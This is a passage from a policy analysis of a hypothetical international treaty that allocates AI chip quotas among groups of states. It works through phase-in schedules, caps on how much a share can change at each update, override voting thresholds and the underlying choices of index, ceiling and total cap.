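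The phase-in creates a security risk because a follower is harder to deter when its compute is closer to the leader's. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Under the phase-in, A would go from having 7.2 times as many chips as B to 2.2 times as many within six years. The treaty would therefore need its best inspections when A had given up most of its advantage in chips, so A would probably want each step of the phase-in to depend on proof that the inspections work.

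Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that parties to a deal like Plan A would have to trust each other's baseline declarations of the compute they already hold, as well as the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He adds that Plan A is meant to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, although according to its own assessment, core work on inspection has not started or is behind schedule. The objection is fair, but a phase-in would make false baselines less valuable over time. If a party declared a million chips too many out of 20 million, it would gain about 670,000 chips of extra quota after the first update, 330,000 after the second and none after the third. It would keep the full advantage if shares were fixed permanently by present holdings.

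Friedman's other point is harder to answer. Verification does not give a state a reason to keep accepting an agreement as relative power shifts, and a phase-in is designed to shift that power. In year six, A would still have a third of its concessions to make, under a new government that had not negotiated any of them.

### Limiting the change at each update

The parties could agree that no share may fall by more than one point per update. The UN tried a scheme of limits for its own scale and dropped it. The example shows why people keep proposing such limits and why the results are disappointing.

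Without a phase-in, the limit holds C at 20.6 per cent at the first update, instead of the 19.1 the formula would give it. Under a level cap, C switches off 200,000 chips instead of 512,000. C's extra 1.56 points have to come from other groups, most naturally from those whose shares are rising, in proportion to their gains. B then gets 18.2 per cent instead of 19.1, and D gets 8.9 instead of 9.5.

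D has given up half of its gain, about 133,000 chips, to cushion a group whose residents earn seven times as much as D's. D would have a strong case for an exemption, and exempting it would leave B to give up all the chips needed for the cushion.

The limit also leaves C's share further from the formula. After the second update, C's share is 19.6 per cent with the limit and 16.7 per cent under the formula, so the gap has grown from 1.56 points to 2.95. C now has nearly twice as much to lose from ending the limit as it had at the beginning, which gives it more reason to resist ending a measure that was meant to be temporary.

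A limit set in chips would be gentler, because no party would ever have to reduce the number it runs and updates would divide only the growth in the total. If the total grows by 20 per cent, the rule has no effect, since every quota in the example rises anyway. But quotas are effectively fixed if the total stays level, because no party can gain a chip unless another volunteers to give one up.

### Overriding the result

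Any treaty of this kind would need a way to override the formula's result. A war might halve a member's income after the statisticians had finalized their data, or someone might find an error in the formula. But the more often parties can use the override for ordinary complaints, the less the formula determines the quotas.

Suppose each party's vote is weighted by its quota, the new table takes effect unless a simple majority rejects it, and E's many states vote together. C and E both lose share at the first update. They hold 52.5 per cent of the votes under the old quotas, enough to reject the update, but only 49.4 per cent under the new ones. Whether C switches off half a million chips would therefore depend on which table the rules use for voting weights.

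A larger majority removes that accident and creates other problems. The votes in the table use the old quotas.

| Parties voting to reject the first update | Votes (per cent) | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority | 80 per cent majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and E | 52.5 | Rejected | Stands | Stands |
| A, C and E | 74.5 | Rejected | Rejected | Stands |
| Everyone except B | 82.7 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

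Under a two-thirds rule, A has the deciding vote, which allows the bargaining that the formula was supposed to prevent. A's own quota is 22 per cent whatever the outcome, so it can seek an unrelated concession either from C and E in return for its vote, or from B and D in return for withholding it from C and E.

An 80 per cent rule stops that coalition but gives a veto to any party with more than 20 per cent of the votes. A has a veto and B does not, so the other four could reject any update that helped B, while nobody could reject one that helped A. The vetoes also change as the quotas change: C loses both its chips and its veto at the first update, and B gains a veto at the second.

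China would be unlikely to accept a rule that left it in B's position. An online critique of *AI 2040* argues that any decision procedure acceptable to the United States will tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa, and that neither will want third countries to hold the deciding vote. One vote per state would not help, since E would then hold nearly all the votes. The treaty could require both A and B to agree to any override. That would reassure the two rivals, but other states could complain that their votes didn't matter, as UN members often do about the Security Council.

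Kokotajlo would probably find an indexed quota too rigid. He expects Plan A to work less like a signed treaty than like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Such contact would be good for handling surprises. It is less suited to scheduled quota updates, because each update leaves someone worse off, and officials with the power to renegotiate everything will be asked to use it.

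Limiting what an override can do may help more than raising the majority required for one. If the parties could only keep the previous table for one more year, and could not write a new one, C might still win a delay after a currency crash, but no party could win a special quota.

### The choices no formula makes

Every version of the example rests on five decisions that its arithmetic takes as given. Under a cap of 20 million chips, they are worth this much:

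| Decision | Two possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting division | Present holdings, or the formula from the first day | A starts with 14.4 million chips or 4.4 million |
| Index variable | Income alone, or population alone | C starts with 5.0 million chips or 1.9 million |
| Ceiling | 22 per cent, or 25 | A starts with 4.4 million chips or 5.0 million |
| Total cap | Level, or 20 per cent higher at each update | C loses 512,000 chips at the first update or gains 250,000 |
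| Override | Two-thirds of votes, or 80 per cent | A, C and E together can reject the first update or cannot |

The choice of starting division shifts ten million chips, about twenty times what C loses at an update. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the equivalent choice for robots to be the hardest part of a robot deal, because no starting point is obviously natural. China leads in robots, so a limit per person would shrink its lead, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. For chips, each country would make the argument the other makes about robots. If a treaty covered both, negotiators might get each country to concede where the other was ahead, but a formula could not produce that bargain.

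The choice of index variable would affect some countries much more than others. B would start with 20 per cent under an income index and 17.5 per cent under a population index, and could accept either. Replacing income with population would cut C's quota by more than 60 per cent and more than triple D's. Countries' technical arguments about which statistic is harder to manipulate would also reflect these interests.

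A ceiling of 25 per cent would not bind in the example, since A's share before that step is 24.97 per cent, and A would gain 0.594 million chips. The lower ceiling withholds those chips on the principle that no country should hold more than a certain share of the world's permitted compute, but statistics cannot determine what that share should be.

Setting the total requires a judgement about danger, and experts disagree widely about that. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the strictest ban on a single training run starts at a thousandth of the compute that the most permissive ones allow. The total also affects the rest of the scheme, because only a growing total can provide the compute for a phase-in and mask C's losses.

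The override terms affect the fewest chips at the outset, but the parties would have to settle them before seeing the first new table, because afterwards C would know that it wanted a low majority for overrides and B would know that it wanted a high one.
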